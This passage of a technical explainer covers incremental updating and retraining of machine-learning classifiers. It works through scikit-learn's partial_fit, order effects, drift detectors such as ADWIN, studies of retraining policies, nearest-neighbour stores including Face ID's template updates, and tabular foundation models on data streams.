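For the earlier example, *x*·*x*′ is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4, so its score rises by 1.83. An input such as (1, −1) has a product of −1, and its score doesn't change. The step changes an old case's score according to how much its features overlap with the new example's, whether or not the two have the same label.

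A smaller learning rate would not have let a single step correct the new example without misclassifying the earlier one. If the step adds *s* times the input, the new example's score becomes −1 + 6*s* and the earlier one's becomes −0.5 + 5*s*. The new example is classified correctly only when *s* exceeds 0.167, but the earlier one is misclassified once *s* exceeds 0.1.

### How late examples lose influence

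By default, the learning rate of SGDClassifier falls as it sees more examples:

*η* = 1/(*α*(*t*₀ + *t*))

Here *t* is the number of examples processed, *α* is the strength of the shrinking (0.0001 by default) and *t*₀ is a constant that matters mainly at the start. After a million examples the rate is about 0.01. If the example (1, 2) arrived then, its probability would rise only from 0.27 to 0.28, so the model would still misclassify it, though it would still classify the earlier example correctly.

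`partial_fit` continues the update count from one call to the next, so a classifier that has run for years responds less and less to new labels unless the owner intervenes. Old word counts in a spam filter have a similar effect. The averaging option, which replaces the current weights with their average over all updates, slows the classifier's response further.

The owner can choose a constant learning rate, which keeps the classifier responsive to both right and wrong labels. The scikit-learn developers describe this trade-off by comparing the Perceptron, which has a constant rate, with SGDClassifier. The Perceptron stays sensitive to badly labelled examples even after training on many examples. SGDClassifier is less affected by them, but it also gives less weight to correctly labelled examples that are unusual and arrive late. Version 1.8 added a "passive-aggressive" option, which sets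 the size of each step according to the classifier's error on that example, up to a cap. The developers advise a low cap for noisy data.

### Why one pass is not an exact update

`partial_fit` makes one pass over the examples it receives, and the result depends on their order, as a second calculation shows. The classifier again starts with weights (1, −1) and bias 0, and trains once on each of the two inputs above with a learning rate of 0.5.

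| Order | Probability for (1, 2), correct label 1 | Probability for (1, 1.5), correct label 0 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) first | 0.31 | 0.41 | (1, 1.5) only |
| (1, 1.5) first | 0.66 | 0.71 | (1, 2) only |

In both cases, the classifier gets the most recent example right and the other wrong. A logistic regression with weights (0, 4) and a bias of −7 would get both right, with scores of 1 and −1. Finding such weights takes repeated passes over both examples, which is what `fit` does.

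The scikit-learn developers report that this kind of training converges after about a million examples, and suggest choosing the number of passes accordingly. A set of 1,000 articles would need about 1,000 passes, but each call to `partial_fit` makes one. Calling it 1,000 times on only the new articles would make the classifier fit them at the expense of the old ones. The developers also advise shuffling the data, which an owner can't do with examples that arrive over months.

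### Compact memories

The order would matter less if the owner could keep a small summary of the old examples that had exactly the same effect on the weights as the examples themselves. The news filter's running average is such a summary.

Linear regression, which predicts a number, also has a compact summary of its past examples. The error on all of them is a quadratic function of the weights, so its lowest point and its curvature describe it completely. The size of this summary depends on the number of features, not the number of examples.

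Logistic regression is less convenient because the curvature each example contributes is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability, and so changes whenever the weights move. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. A fixed summary is therefore approximate, and it becomes less accurate as the weights move away from those used to compute it.

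Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, update the summary after every batch. Their memory is a set of vectors as long as an input, each with its own importance. They are computed rather than copied from the data, so they need not match any real example. The update has two steps:

1. Train on the new batch until the error settles, with a penalty for moving the weights away from their old values and another for changing the predictions on the memory vectors.
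2. Compute a new memory whose curvature at the new weights matches the combined curvature of the new batch and the old memory.

They tested this on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, arriving in ten batches of 100 classes. A large pretrained, frozen image network turned each photograph into a list of features, and only the logistic regression on top was trained. Training on everything at once reached 77.6% accuracy. With a memory equivalent to 0.3% of the data, the method reached 60%, compared with 30% for replay, which stored the same amount of randomly chosen old examples. With a 2% memory, the method reached 74%.

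Averages over batches can hide uneven forgetting. In a smaller test, the classifier learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, two digits at a time. With a memory of 1%, average accuracy was 84%, but it was 98% on the digits 6 and 7 and only 62% on 4 and 5. With a memory of 10%, the average was 92% and accuracy on 4 and 5 was 86%.

This is strong evidence that an owner can add batches to a logistic regression without keeping all the old data. It doesn't improve `partial_fit` itself, because the method needs many passes over each batch and a separate calculation for the memory. The method also needs the feature extractor to stay frozen, because if the network that produces the features changes, the stored vectors no longer match its output.

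### What the method does not provide

`partial_fit` changes the classifier in place and returns the same object. The old weights are lost unless the owner copied the object or saved it to a file beforehand. Scikit-learn's `clone` function copies only the settings and returns an untrained classifier, so it can't be used to keep the old weights.

There is also no method for withdrawing an example. One would be simple to write for naive Bayes, since subtracting counts is as exact as adding them. For a gradient learner, subtracting the example's step doesn't work, because later steps depended on it. When (1, 2) comes first, subtracting its step at the end leaves weights (0.60, −1.59) and a bias of −0.40, whereas a classifier that had learned only from (1, 1.5) would have weights (0.81, −1.28) and a bias of −0.19. The results differ because the second step was about twice as large as it would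 have been without the first.

Finally, `partial_fit` doesn't test the classifier on earlier cases. In the worked example, it would return normally even though the update made the classifier misclassify (1, 1.5). Scikit-learn 1.9 introduced experimental callbacks, which let a developer run extra code at key points of `fit`. According to scikit-learn, only a few of its learners support them. The developer would still have to supply the old cases and the comparison with the previous version of the classifier.

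### When the meaning of a label changes

Withdrawing examples matters most when the class definitions change. Suppose a bank marks payments above 5,000 as suspicious and then lowers the threshold to 3,000. Every past payment between the two amounts now has the wrong label. This is concept drift, but the bank knows when it happened and which cases it affects.

Adding corrected examples works less well than removing the wrong ones. Suppose a naive Bayes classifier has counted 200 such payments as genuine. Adding them again as suspicious gives 200 in each class, so the amount counts as neutral evidence. If the originals are removed first, the counts are 200 suspicious and none genuine, as the new rule requires.

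Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, tested a method for finding the old examples that a new rule affects. The method compares the old and new rules, and uses records of how each past case got its label to skip cases whose labels can't have changed. For example, if a payment is suspicious only when the amount is high and the device is unfamiliar, a payment from a familiar device stays genuine whatever the amount threshold. The method applies the new rule to the remaining cases, then trains the existing classifier on the relabelled cases and some unaffected ones to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

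The tests used four data sets, covering mobile payments, census records, network traffic and scientific papers, with rules that Lamaakal made up and then altered. These are the averages over five kinds of alteration:

| Method | Accuracy | Old records processed again | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 82.7% | 0% | 0 s |
| Plain online updating | 87.9% | 12.5% | 241 s |
| Replay | 89.2% | 17.5% | 325 s |
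| Repair of affected cases | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |

Plain online updating, which was the closest of these methods to calling `partial_fit` on revised examples, recovered about half as much accuracy as full retraining. The targeted repair recovered about 95% as much.

Lamaakal proves that the method finds every affected record if the rules are fully computable and the records of past decisions are sound. In tests it found 94.6% of them, leaving about one wrong label in twenty in the data. The method loses its advantage when a new rule changes most of the labels, or when classification depends on human judgement that nobody has written down as a rule.

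The system also stores each version of the classifier with its rule. When an old rule returned after two others, the system loaded the stored version and repaired it, reaching 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.5% the first time. Full retraining reached only 84.8% when the rule returned. This is odd, because retraining on correctly relabelled data should produce much the same classifier both times, so the comparison with replay, which reached 88.7%, is probably more informative.

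### How other libraries handle updates

Dask is a Python library for data too large for one computer's memory. Dask-ML's *Incremental Learning* describes a wrapper that passes the data to a scikit-learn classifier one block at a time through `partial_fit`. Each update starts from the result of the last, so the blocks have to be processed in sequence and adding computers hardly speeds up the training. The owner still has to list all the classes.

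Because the wrapper also has a `fit` method, users can easily forget that `partial_fit` makes only one pass. In the example on the page, the developers set a maximum of 100 passes, but that setting has no effect on `partial_fit`. The resulting classifier was right on 66% of the 100 artificial examples it had trained on. The data set is tiny, but an owner could easily mistake this result for that of full training.

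River, a Python library for data streams, trains models on one example at a time with `learn_one`. Each input is a set of named features instead of a row of fixed length, so a linear model can add a weight for a word when the word first appears. Its one-versus-rest classifier adds a binary classifier when a new class appears. Calling `predict_one` before `learn_one` on each example gives test-then-train evaluation with little extra work. River can remove old values from some running statistics, such as averages, but it has no general way to undo a classifier's training on an example.

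Gradient boosting libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM build a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. To continue training, the owner supplies the existing model and more examples, and the library adds trees at the end. If the owner supplies only new examples, the added trees correct errors on those alone, but they apply to every later input, so predictions on old cases can still change. The earlier trees stay the same, so the owner can easily recover the previous version exactly by predicting with only those trees. LightGBM can also keep the shape of the trees and overwrite their outputs with a mix of, by default, 90% of the old value and 10% of the new one.

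| Library | How the owner adds examples | A class not declared at the start | Return to the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | In batches | Error | Only from a saved copy |
| Dask-ML | In blocks, passed to scikit-learn | Error | Only from a saved copy |
| River | One at a time | Some classifiers accept it | Only from a saved copy |
| XGBoost, LightGBM | As data for additional trees | Not possible | Ignore the added trees |

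### A safer update call

None of these libraries has a single call that adds examples, removes others, checks the result and keeps the old version. The design below comes from analysing the problems above and doesn't describe existing software.

| The call would take | Reason |
|---|---|
| The version to start from | The owner may want to update an older version than the one in use |
| New examples, each with an identifier, a date and the rule in force when someone labelled it | A later change of rule then identifies the labels to review |
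| Identifiers of examples to withdraw | Wrong labels need removing, not outvoting |
| Reference cases with labels that are still correct, and a limit on negative flips for each class | Average accuracy can rise while important cases break |

| The call would return | Reason |
|---|---|
| A new version, leaving the old one unchanged | The owner can compare the two and go back |
| The reference cases that flipped, in both directions | The owner can see which cases broke |
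| A statement of whether the update was exact | The same call can be exact for counts and approximate for gradients |
| A list of the examples behind the new version | Withdrawing one later requires knowing where it went |

In the worked example, the call would train a copy of the classifier on (1, 2), find that its prediction for the reference case (1, 1.5) had changed, and return the copy along with a list containing that case. The owner could then reject the update, or train on both examples together until the classifier got both right.

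The owner of a gradient learner could use `partial_fit` to remove an example's influence by restoring the last version saved before the example arrived and repeating the later updates without it. With the same settings and order, this gives exactly the classifier that would have existed if the example had never arrived. An owner who saves a version every week and discovers a bad label from three weeks ago would have to repeat about three weeks of updates. This requires keeping the examples from that period, which may be impossible if they contain private data.

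A check against reference cases can miss damage to other inputs. If an update breaks one input in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 reference cases has about a 37% chance of containing none of the broken ones, so rare but important inputs need to be added deliberately. Someone also has to review the reference labels whenever a rule changes, or the check will reject updates that correctly follow the new rule.

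## An experiment on when to retrain

An owner who can update a classifier still has to decide when, if ever, to replace it through full retraining. Many companies retrain on a fixed schedule, such as every night, while others wait until the classifier starts making more mistakes. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs. When the classifier took a gradient step on every new example, all the policies did about equally well, including never retraining. The choice mattered a great deal when the classifier stayed frozen between retrainings, and the fixed schedule usually did best.

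### The simulation

Each run sends a stream of labelled examples through a logistic regression, scikit-learn's `SGDClassifier`, and scores it with test-then-train evaluation.

The synthetic streams have 10,000 examples with ten numerical features each. The correct class depends on a weighted sum of the features, and after 5,000 examples, the simulator changes the weights. In abrupt drift, it switches to the new weights at once. In gradual drift, it moves to them over 1,000 examples, and in recurring drift, it alternates between the old and new weights every 1,000 examples.

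Dasari also used two real data sets. LUFlow contains records of network traffic, labelled benign or malicious, and LendingClub contains loans that borrowers either repaid or defaulted on. Each stream has 50,000 examples and joins records from contrasting periods or conditions, such as loans from before and after changes in underwriting policy. Dasari then added the three artificial drift patterns, so only some of the drift in these tests comes from the real data.

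The owner can retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, each time on recent examples. The new model takes effect after a delay of 11, 105 or 520 examples. Some extra runs used delays of 3 and 2,050. During the delay the old model keeps making predictions, and the owner can't start another retraining.

There are four policies:

- Never retrain.
- Retrain periodically, at equal intervals that use up the budget. With 20 retrainings and 10,000 examples, the interval is 500.
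- Retrain when the share of mistakes in the last 200 predictions exceeds a threshold, which is 27% for the synthetic streams.
- Retrain when ADWIN, a statistical test, finds that the error rate has changed.

The main score is accuracy after the drift begins. Dasari counts a difference between two policies as practically significant if it exceeds 2 percentage points and is more than half its standard deviation across streams.

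### How ADWIN and similar detectors work

The error threshold requires the owner to know the classifier's normal error rate. ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", instead compares the classifier's recent record with its earlier one:

1. After each prediction, add a 1 to a window of results if the classifier was wrong and a 0 if it was right.
2. Cut the window into an older and a newer part, and compare their error rates. Repeat this for different cutting points.
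3. If the difference at any cut exceeds a limit *ε*, report a change and drop the oldest results until the two parts no longer differ that much.

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the limit as

*ε* = √( ln(4*W*/*δ*) / (2*m*) )

Here *W* is the number of results in the window, *m* is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and *δ* sets how readily the test gives false alarms. Dasari used a window size of 500 and a *δ* of 0.002. If the cut falls in the middle, *m* is 250 and *ε* is √(13.8/500), or about 0.17, so the error rates in the two halves must differ by about 17 percentage points before ADWIN reports a change.

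The examples in ADWIN's window can also be used for retraining. *Concept Drift Detector Examples*, from the documentation for Menelaus, a Python library for detecting drift, retrains a classifier after each alarm on the examples left in the window. After the first alarm, the window still includes examples from before the change, so ADWIN keeps raising alarms until most of the window comes from after it.

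Other error-based detectors compare the current error rate with the lowest one so far. Khan and Sadaoui describe one, RDDM, that adds the current error rate to its standard deviation. It gives a warning when that sum reaches the lowest rate plus two of the lowest rate's standard deviations, and reports drift at three. If the lowest rate is 20% over 1,000 examples, its standard deviation is about 1.3 points, so the warning comes when the sum reaches about 22.5% and the drift signal at about 23.8%. The owner can start collecting examples at the warning and have some ready for retraining if the drift is confirmed.

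### What the runs showed

These are the average accuracies after the drift began:

| Data | Between retrainings | Never retrain | Periodic | Error threshold | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Updated | 77.4% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Synthetic | Frozen | 50.5% | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% |
| LUFlow | Updated | 96.0% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| LUFlow | Frozen | 28.7% | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% |
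| LendingClub | Updated | 71.5% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
| LendingClub | Frozen | 48.9% | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% |

Comparing every pair of policies on three data sets and three kinds of drift gives 54 comparisons. When the classifier was updated after every example, none of them showed a practically significant difference. Nine differences were statistically significant, but all were below 1.5 points. The gradient steps had already adapted the classifier by the time any policy retrained it. On LendingClub, periodic retraining did slightly worse than no retraining, because each new model was trained on a small set of recent examples and lost what the old one had learned.

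With a frozen classifier, 44 of the 54 comparisons were practically significant. The 28.7% on LUFlow is far worse than guessing between two classes. The added drift must therefore have reversed many of the labels, and real drift is seldom so severe.

The kind of drift also matters. These are the results for frozen classifiers on the synthetic streams:

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
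| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |

Periodic retraining beat both triggers by 8.6 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift, and these differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The triggers did better under recurring drift, but the error threshold's 4.1-point lead over periodic retraining was not significant. The 3,933 runs are not all independent, because the synthetic results come from ten random streams for each kind of drift, and the results for each real data set come from three.

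### Why the triggers lost

The error-threshold policy wasted retrainings on noise. Before the drift, the classifier's error rate was about 23.8%, so a window of 200 predictions contained 47.6 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The policy retrains the classifier when a window contains more than 54 mistakes. About one window in eight exceeds that threshold by chance, and the period before the drift has 25 separate windows.

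With a frozen model and a delay of 11 examples, the policy retrained 11.7 times on average before the drift and never afterwards. The three budgets also average 11.7 retrainings, so the policy had none left when the drift began. In an early test with a budget of five retrainings and the same settings for every stream, the policy used all five before the drift on two streams and all five after it on a third.

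A higher threshold would probably have avoided most of this. At 35%, which Dasari also tried during tuning, a false alarm needs more than 70 mistakes, nearly four standard deviations above the average. The policy would still have reacted quickly to an abrupt change, which raises a frozen model's error rate to about 51%. The window's error rate would have passed 35% after roughly 80 new examples, compared with about 25 for a threshold of 27%. But Dasari's tuning rule chose the fastest trigger that gave at most one false alarm, and 27% met that condition on the tuning streams. The experiment shows that a badly set trigger does worse than a schedule, but it is weaker evidence about a well-set one. A schedule does avoid the risk of choosing a bad threshold.

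ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its budget with frozen models under gradual drift. The error rate rises by about 27 points over 1,000 examples, so if a window of 500 lies within the transition, its two halves differ by only about 7 points, far less than the 17 needed for detection. After the transition, the error rate is high but steady, and ADWIN detects only changes.

The window size may be partly to blame. ADWIN normally lets its window grow while nothing changes. With 5,000 older results and 300 new ones, the limit falls to about 12 points, and this gradual drift would exceed it around 600 examples into the transition. If Dasari's figure of 500 is a cap on the window, the cap discards the older results that make slow changes detectable.

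Retraining as soon as an alarm detects a change also has a drawback, because most of the recent examples still follow the old rule and a model trained on them may be out of date from the start. A schedule corrects this at the next retraining, but with a trigger there may be no further retraining.

The schedule's poor result under recurring drift could be partly because its retraining times coincided with the rule changes. The correct rule changes every 1,000 examples, and the schedules retrain every 500, 1,000 or 2,000. If a retraining starts exactly when the rule changes, the new model learns the old rule. With ten retrainings counted from the start of the stream, this would happen every time. An interval of 900 would have been a fairer test.

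### The cost of a slow release

When the delay is longer than the interval between scheduled retrainings, the owner has to skip some of them. The schedule with 20 retrainings starts one every 500 examples. If each takes 520 examples to come into use, the next is due before the last has finished, so the owner skips every second retraining and only about ten take place. The schedules with 5 and 10 retrainings skip none, so the three schedules use 83% of their budgets on average, which is the figure Dasari reports.

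Accuracy under periodic retraining nevertheless fell by less than 1 point under abrupt and gradual drift as the delay rose from 11 to 520 examples. This is surprisingly little, because using a model with 49% accuracy instead of 76% for another 509 examples should lower accuracy by nearly 3 points over the 5,000 examples after an abrupt change. Perhaps the slower retraining runs included more examples from after the change, which would have made the new models better.

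The delay raised the error-threshold policy's accuracy under abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the owner couldn't start a new retraining while one was under way and so still had some retrainings left when the drift came. This is slightly better than the schedule, which averaged 70.3% across all delays and scored a little lower at the longest. Dasari recommends periodic retraining when delays are long, but these figures don't support that for abrupt drift.

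Delays in industry can be much longer than the time it takes to train a model. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied a system at the bank BGL BNP Paribas that classifies transactions as accepted or refused. Correct labels typically take 10 days to arrive, and checking and releasing a new model takes another 28. The newest training example is therefore 38 days old when the model goes into use. If the bank retrains every 30 days, that example is 68 days old by the time the next model is released.

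Simonetto and colleagues tested 16 ways of scheduling retraining and found that ignoring these delays in an evaluation can overstate the benefit of drift detectors by up to 39.86%. Their simulation lets scheduled retrainings overlap, so a long delay makes models older but doesn't use up or cancel later retrainings. An owner who can run two releases at once avoids the skipped retrainings in Dasari's experiment.

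### Whether a retraining is worth its price

Dasari's score does not reward leaving part of the budget unspent, so a policy that spends the whole budget has an advantage over one that holds back, as ADWIN often did.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put a price on each retraining instead. Their total cost is

cost = *α* × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

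The ratio *α* is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. In a test on predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall, a model that was never retrained averaged about 65% accuracy, and retraining whenever ADWIN detected a change raised this to 70%. Over about eight periods, the 5-point gain saves 0.4 times the cost of getting a whole period wrong. ADWIN triggered one retraining on average, which is worth it if *α* is 0.1 but not if it is 0.9.

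ADWIN made the same decisions at both prices because its test doesn't take the price into account. A policy with perfect knowledge of the future would never have retrained at the high price, and would have retrained 5.6 times on average at the low one. Dasari also concludes, by another route, that detecting a change in the error rate is different from deciding whether a retraining is worth its price.

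Regol and colleagues propose to answer the second question directly. Their method uses the records of a few earlier models to forecast how accurate the current model and a possible replacement would be in later periods. It retrains if doing so lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost. On six of seven data sets, it had the lowest cost of the methods tested. On the electricity data set, it retrained an average of 0.1 times at the high price and 2.5 times at the low one.

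The two studies' results on schedules differ. On six of the seven data sets tested by Regol and colleagues, ADWIN at its stricter setting had a lower cost than a schedule whose frequency was chosen from past data, though most of the differences were small. Their ADWIN monitored the mix of labels instead of the classifier's errors, and most of their models were boosted trees. Dasari's ranking of schedules over triggers may therefore not hold in general.

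In *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, Beytur, de Veciana and colleagues study how to spend a limited training budget when the correct rule changes suddenly at random times. They prove that it is best to train at full capacity straight after each change if rules that have lasted longer tend to have less time left. In one simulated case, this reduced the average error measure by up to 71.8% compared with spending the same budget evenly. If rules that have lasted longer tend to have more time left, the owner should wait before training, since a new rule may soon disappear. These results assume that the owner learns of each change almost immediately, but Dasari's triggers often failed to detect changes that quickly.

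Khan and Sadaoui's comparison of 15 methods supports Dasari's other main finding, that continuous learning matters more than the choice of detector. They retrained two kinds of classifier whenever a detector reported drift, and scored them by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. On synthetic streams with abrupt drift, decision trees averaged 0.60 or 0.61 with each of the six detectors that compare windows of results. Adaptive Random Forest, which updates many trees with every example and replaces those that get worse, scored 0.94. It still uses drift detection, with a detector for each tree.

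This evidence against detectors is weaker than it looks. On two of the three abrupt streams, classifiers retrained by window-based detectors scored around 0.5, so something was wrong with the retraining itself, perhaps the small window of 50 examples. On real data, two families of detector also have the same scores to two decimals, including one outlier, which suggests a copying error.

### How far the results carry over

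Dasari's strongest result is that per-example updates make retraining policies irrelevant. But the simulation favours such updates because they use none of the budget and take effect immediately, while each retrained model is delayed. At the bank, security rules forbid learning from unchecked live data, so the frozen classifier is the realistic case.

The streams are also short. If Dasari kept scikit-learn's default learning rate, which falls with every example, a classifier that had run for years would adapt much more slowly than these did, and retraining it might well help. Dasari also notes that a neural network may behave differently from the linear classifier used here.

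All the policies rely on getting the correct label straight after each prediction. If labels were delayed, both the triggers and the per-example updates would react late. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, who worked with the telecoms company Ericsson, point out in *Time to Retrain?* (2024) that labelling every case is often unrealistic in production. Their system, CDSeer, has experts label at most about 1% of the data and trains a second classifier with those labels. An ordinary error-based detector then monitors how often the two classifiers disagree. On one of Ericsson's own data sets, CDSeer used 99% fewer labels than the best earlier method of this kind, and its precision in detecting drift was 57.1% better.

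Dasari rejected three of five candidate real data sets. In a set of card payments, 190 of 428 features had shifted, but the classifier didn't consistently get worse. Fraud made up only 3.5% of these payments, and the errors were so irregular that ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. In data from a wind farm, the years with enough positive cases were too close together to build several separate streams. In data from pump sensors, the classifier was over 99.9% accurate before and after the drift. These are sensible reasons to leave data out of a comparison of policies, but they mean that the results apply to streams in which drift makes the classifier substantially worse. The best policy for the payments classifier might be not to retrain it.

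The study also can't show forgetting, because it scores each classifier only on the current stream, not on earlier cases. The frozen model's fall to about 49% suggests that roughly half the synthetic inputs keep their correct class under the new rule, and the updated classifier may now get some of these wrong that it got right before. Dasari could check by comparing the updated classifier on those inputs with a copy saved just before the drift.

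## Models that store their examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by taking a vote among the stored examples closest to it. It has no weights to adjust, so it doesn't need retraining.

Suppose each input is a single number, and the classifier gives it the label of the closest stored number. The store holds 1 and 2, labelled A, and 6 and 7, labelled B. The owner then adds 4, labelled B.

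| Input | Closest before | Answer before | Closest after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 and 2, both 0.5 away | A | 1 and 2, both 0.5 away | A |
| 3.5 | 2, which is 1.5 away | A | 4, which is 0.5 away | B |

The update moves the boundary between the classes from 4, halfway between 2 and 6, to 3, halfway between 2 and 4. Only inputs between 3 and 4 get a different answer.

### Local updates and what they cost

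A gradient step on a logistic regression can change the score of almost any input, but with nearest neighbours the owner can work out in advance which answers an update could change. If a bank adds a fraudulent hotel booking to the stored examples, the classifier will still classify supermarket payments as it did before.

The owner can also undo the update by deleting the 4, which moves the boundary back to exactly where it was. Adding a class is just as easy, because the first example labelled C creates it, whereas scikit-learn's `partial_fit` needs the full list of classes at the start.

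A wrong label also causes local errors. If someone adds 1.5 with the label B by mistake, the classifier gets inputs between 1.25 and 1.75 wrong. A vote among the three closest examples would correct the answer at 1.5, because 1 and 2 outvote the mistake. But a larger vote also weakens correct updates. With three votes, adding the 4 moves the boundary only from 4 to 3.5.

Most of the computation happens at prediction time. A plain search compares the input with every stored example on every feature, so a million examples with 100 features take about 100 million comparisons per prediction. Small stores are manageable. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (Callies, Ntoutsi and Zimek, 2026) reports that an unoptimised Python program with 1,024 stored examples handled about 500 inputs a second.

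Irrelevant features are a harder problem. Suppose each number also comes with a day of the month that has nothing to do with its class. The store holds 2 on day 5 (class A) and 6 on day 19 (class B), and the new input is 1.5 on day 20. The new input is about 15 from the first example and about 4.6 from the second, so the answer is B. Putting both features on the same scale would fix this case, but a hundred useless features would still outweigh one useful one. A decision tree can learn to ignore the day, but the nearest-neighbour rule can't, because it has no training step.

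### How Face ID updates itself

Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognising its owner's face, also updates itself by storing examples. Apple's *Facial matching security* explains that neural networks turn each image of a face into a mathematical representation, which the phone compares with those it stored when the owner set up Face ID.

After a successful match, the phone may keep the new representation, if its quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches. It can also learn from a failed match, for example after the owner has shaved off a thick beard. If the match quality was above a certain threshold and the owner enters the passcode straight away, the passcode serves as the label, and the phone takes another image and adds its representation to the stored data.

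The phone discards these additions after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the owner's face stops matching them. Resetting Face ID deletes them at once. Growing the beard back therefore doesn't permanently widen the range of faces that unlock the phone.

Apple does not publish the matching rule, the threshold or the number of matches, so it is unclear whether Face ID uses nearest neighbours, an average or something else. Apple describes the update as a change to the stored data and does not mention retraining the networks on the phone. Some image classifiers likewise combine a fixed network with stored examples.

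The passcode is an imperfect label because it shows only that someone knows the code. Under the published rule, a sibling who knows the passcode and looks enough like the owner for a near miss could get their own face added. The expiry limits how long such a mistake lasts.

### Deciding what to keep

A data stream keeps supplying examples, so the store needs a size limit. The simplest policy is a sliding window, which adds each new example and drops the oldest. Choosing the window's length involves the same trade-off as choosing the training window in full retraining.

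Losing, Hammer and Wersing, in *KNN Classifier with Self Adjusting Memory for Heterogeneous Concept Drift*, designed a classifier called SAM-kNN to avoid having to choose. It gives closer examples more weight in the vote, so one that is 0.5 away counts three times as much as one that is 1.5 away. It also keeps two memories:

- The short-term memory is a sliding window that adjusts its own length. The classifier compares its test-then-train error on the whole window, the latest half, the latest quarter and so on, and keeps the length with the lowest error.
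- The long-term memory takes the examples that drop out of the window, unless they contradict recent ones, and compresses them when space runs out. Together the two memories hold at most 5,000 examples.

For each prediction, SAM-kNN uses the short-term memory, the long-term memory or both combined, depending on which has recently been the most accurate.

The classifier has a cleaning step that deletes long-term examples that contradict new ones. Suppose the short-term memory holds a 5 labelled B, and a 4 arrives, also labelled B. The long-term memory holds 1 and 3, both labelled A. The two recent examples are 1 apart, so the classifier deletes any long-term example within 1 of the 4 that has a different label. It deletes the 3 and keeps the 1.

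With cleaning, removing an example no longer exactly undoes its addition, as it does in a plain store. If the 4 had the wrong label, removing it later doesn't bring back the 3. Callies and colleagues add that an example that looks like an outlier today may be the first sign of a new pattern, so cleaning can delete useful evidence. Cleaning is also slow, since its worst-case work grows slightly faster than the square of the number of stored examples, while the work of a plain search grows in proportion to that number.

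One study compared SAM-kNN with a plain window of 1,024 examples on an artificial stream in which the rare class became the common one and then rare again. It scored each method by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the two classes, which is low if either accuracy is low. When one class was very rare, SAM-kNN's score fell notably faster than the plain window's. Part of the difference may come from the number of neighbours that voted, which was 5 for SAM-kNN and 20 for the plain window. SAM-kNN did very well on streams with rare, isolated examples, where keeping old examples helps.

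One method keeps the plain window of stored examples but changes how it counts votes. Suppose the window holds 950 genuine payments and 50 fraudulent ones, and the 20 closest to a new payment include 17 genuine and 3 fraudulent. An ordinary vote classifies the new payment as genuine. Dividing each count by the size of its class gives 17/950 = 0.018 for genuine and 3/50 = 0.06 for fraudulent, so the adjusted vote classifies it as fraudulent. This adjustment catches more of the rare class but lowers overall accuracy. In tests, which all used artificial data, the method generally did worse than its competitors on streams without change.

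### Tables as context

A tabular foundation model also bases its predictions on stored examples, but it replaces the fixed distance measure with a large neural network. The network is a transformer, which uses an operation called attention to relate all the items in its input to one another. Its developers train it once, on a huge number of artificial tables, to predict one row's missing label from the labelled rows in the same table.

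The owner of a classifier gives a trained network some labelled rows, called the context, and a new row whose class is unknown. The network returns a probability for each class without changing any of its parameters. The owner updates the classifier by changing the labelled rows, so the classifier is a lazy learner even though it contains a large trained network.

The initial training happens only once. Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* that training an early model, TabPFN, took 20 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs).

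In these models, unlike in nearest neighbours, a new row can in principle change any prediction, not just those for nearby points, because the network processes all the rows together. The advantage is that the network can use the context to determine which features matter.

### Sixteen methods on nine streams

*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models on Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with older methods on five real streams and four artificial ones, with between 18,159 and 163,477 examples each. The tasks on the real streams were to predict whether electricity prices would rise, whether it rained, which household a day of smart-meter readings came from, which building a webcam image showed and what a person wearing position sensors was doing. Each artificial stream had a different form of drift: abrupt, gradual, incremental or recurring.

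All sixteen methods went through the same test-then-train evaluation, with labels available immediately unless the test varied this. Methods with a memory could keep 1,000 labelled rows. The foundation models ran on a GPU and the others on ordinary processors. These are some of the results, averaged over the nine streams:

| Method | Type | Accuracy | Time per prediction | Cloud cost per million predictions |
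|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM, latest rows | Foundation model | 86.9% | 167 ms | $26.00 |
| TabICL v2, latest rows | Foundation model | 86.0% | 58 ms | $9.08 |
| TabPFN v1, latest rows | Foundation model | 80.5% | 103 ms | $16.00 |
| EvoAutoML | Automatic search over models | 81.0% | 37 ms | $3.91 |
| Streaming Random Patches | Many decision trees | 80.3% | 8.5 ms | $0.90 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | Many decision trees | 79.1% | 6.3 ms | $0.67 |
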